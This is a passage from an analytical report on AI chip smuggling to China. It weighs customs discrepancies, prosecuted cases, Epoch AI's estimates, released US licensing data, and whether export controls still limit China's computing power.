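Customs data can reveal larger flows. If goods leave one country lawfully and arrive in another, both should record them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because a smuggler has good reason to mislead officials in Malaysia but less reason to mislead those in China, where the sale is legal.

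At $50,000 per chip, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 chips. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. China may record where a server was assembled, for example, while Malaysia records the port to which it was first sent. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. Epoch says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling, and the data don't support a much stronger claim.

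### What prosecutors have documented

Epoch's list lets readers separate what prosecutors have alleged from what only journalists have reported. The criminal cases on it are Super Micro, three other American cases and the $390 million Singapore case.

| What is counted | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips believed to have reached China under one plea deal | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| All criminal cases, with only the $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors say went to China in spring 2025 | About 36,000 | About 48,000 |
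| All criminal cases, with everything that Super Micro's customer bought | About 99,000 | About 160,000 |
| Epoch's whole list, including press reports | About 157,000 | About 282,000 |
| Epoch's median estimate | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The second row assumes that the $510 million of servers contained the same mix of chips as the rest of the $2.5 billion. Later cases would not change the totals much. The 74 servers in the Keelung indictment, for instance, would add about 600 chips if each held eight.

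Defendants have admitted sending fewer than 2,000 chips to China, while Epoch's model allows an estimate of over 600,000. The count from admissions is far too low as an estimate of the trade, because courts take years and deal only with people the authorities can charge. The model's estimate depends heavily on a detection rate that nobody knows. Criminal charges that fall between these figures are probably the best evidence of large-scale smuggling, because prosecutors have to support them with documents.

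### Smuggled, licensed and Chinese-made chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents. If smuggled chips were a third of China's share, China had about 9% of the world total with them and would have had about 6% without them. Using customs and production data, Epoch AI similarly estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. With a 72% American share, smuggling would have cut the US lead over China from roughly 12:1 to 8:1.

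Smuggled chips are a large benefit to China. Before the April 2025 restrictions, China legally imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power is three times that.

The smuggled total also exceeds what China could make. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler estimated that Huawei could produce about 200,000 advanced chips that year, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). Even if each had matched an H100, they would have provided less than half of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half an H100's performance. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast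 memory that sits beside the processor.

Legal sales could soon be larger than either. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing data that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

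The licences mostly cover chips such as Nvidia's H200, which has about the same processing power as an H100, and AMD's somewhat faster MI325X. BIS therefore approved more computing power in six months than smugglers probably delivered in the previous two years.

But BIS's tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark these transactions "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out. Nvidia has said it stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. Smugglers also sell newer chips that BIS does not license for China. Epoch thinks about half the chips smugglers delivered in 2025 were Blackwells.

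### Weaker deterrence

Diversion on this scale also makes the rules less of a deterrent. Grunewald and Fist note that China has a long history of smuggling American technology and that this has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. Epoch's list includes 7,200 chips handled by two brokers known only as William and Mike, so even when the press reports a deal, investigators may not be able to identify anyone to charge.

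By the earlier calculation, fines alone would deter smugglers only if BIS caught at least 14% of them at mid-2025 prices, or 39% at October 2026 prices. Epoch thinks 25% of diversion has come to light. Fining everyone behind that share would have been enough in 2025 but not in 2026, and in practice BIS can fine only some of them.

### Licence conditions that nobody can check

American officials can check some conditions of the H200 licences, such as the cap on volume. The ban on military use is harder to check, because once a chip is running in a Chinese data centre, officials depend largely on what the buyer tells them.

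Even an honest seller can misjudge a buyer. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer it accuses of helping China's military. The committee acknowledged that there was no public indication that DeepSeek was a military contractor when Nvidia gave it technical support. Anyone checking the company then would have found an ordinary commercial customer.

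The released licence data show the same problem on a larger scale. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). A listed company will not necessarily use these chips for military work, and Tencent has plenty of civilian uses for them, but US officials could not easily detect military use if it happened.

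The House committee also says that Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with some of its sales. The fronts are only suspected, and the request may not have been approved. If the committee is right, though, a licence application would have alerted officials to the diversion risk before any chip moved, which a sales record cannot do.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without know-your-customer information, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power. Such information would help with data centres outside China, where operators have a reason to cooperate, but it would be much harder to collect inside China and even harder to trust there.

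### Wider restrictions on other countries

A government that cannot tell which buyers in Malaysia are smuggling can either let all of them buy or make all of them ask permission. BIS chose the second option in November 2026, when it required licences for five countries. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to* (2026) links the rule to reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad.

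Epoch's trade data support the choice of Malaysia. But the shipments C4ADS found also passed through Vietnam and India, which are not among the five countries. Another part of the rule may cover Vietnam. If smugglers move to countries with lighter rules, BIS will be under pressure to add those countries too.

Honest buyers bear much of the cost, because waiting for a licence is expensive. Better tracing would let BIS treat a company that can account for its chips differently from one that cannot. Without it, BIS has to judge buyers largely by their address and ownership.

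### Whether the controls still slow China

Quartz wrote in 2025 that a thriving black market had made the debate over chip exports "largely academic", citing Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. Grunewald and Fist judged, more cautiously, that smuggling "significantly undermines" the controls. They found that of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. If Chinese developers depend this heavily on foreign chips, each smuggled chip helps them a great deal.

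The same dependence is also the best argument that the controls matter. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. The controls on chipmaking equipment help keep that percentage low, and smuggling AI chips does not weaken those controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world.

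Black-market prices are also evidence that the controls have not failed. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as Chinese buyers wanted, competition between them would push the price down towards the American price plus the cost of smuggling. Instead, asking prices for a B300 server rose during 2026 to five or six times the American price. Growing demand for AI probably explains part of the rise. But a company that pays five times as much gets a fifth as many chips for its money, so the controls still limit what it can buy.

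Quartz's judgement goes too far if the controls are meant to keep the United States well ahead. Smuggling has probably reduced the American lead considerably, but has not come close to eliminating it. But if the top of Epoch's range is right, smuggled chips make up more than half of China's AI computing power, and it would be much harder to say that the controls were working as intended.

The controls do worse if the aim is to keep advanced chips away from China's military altogether. A weapons laboratory may need only a few hundred chips, so even 36,000 diverted chips could supply many laboratories. The 56 chips in C4ADS's contracts may be worrying despite their small number, because most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. A larger American lead would not help much, since a laboratory would already have the chips it needed.
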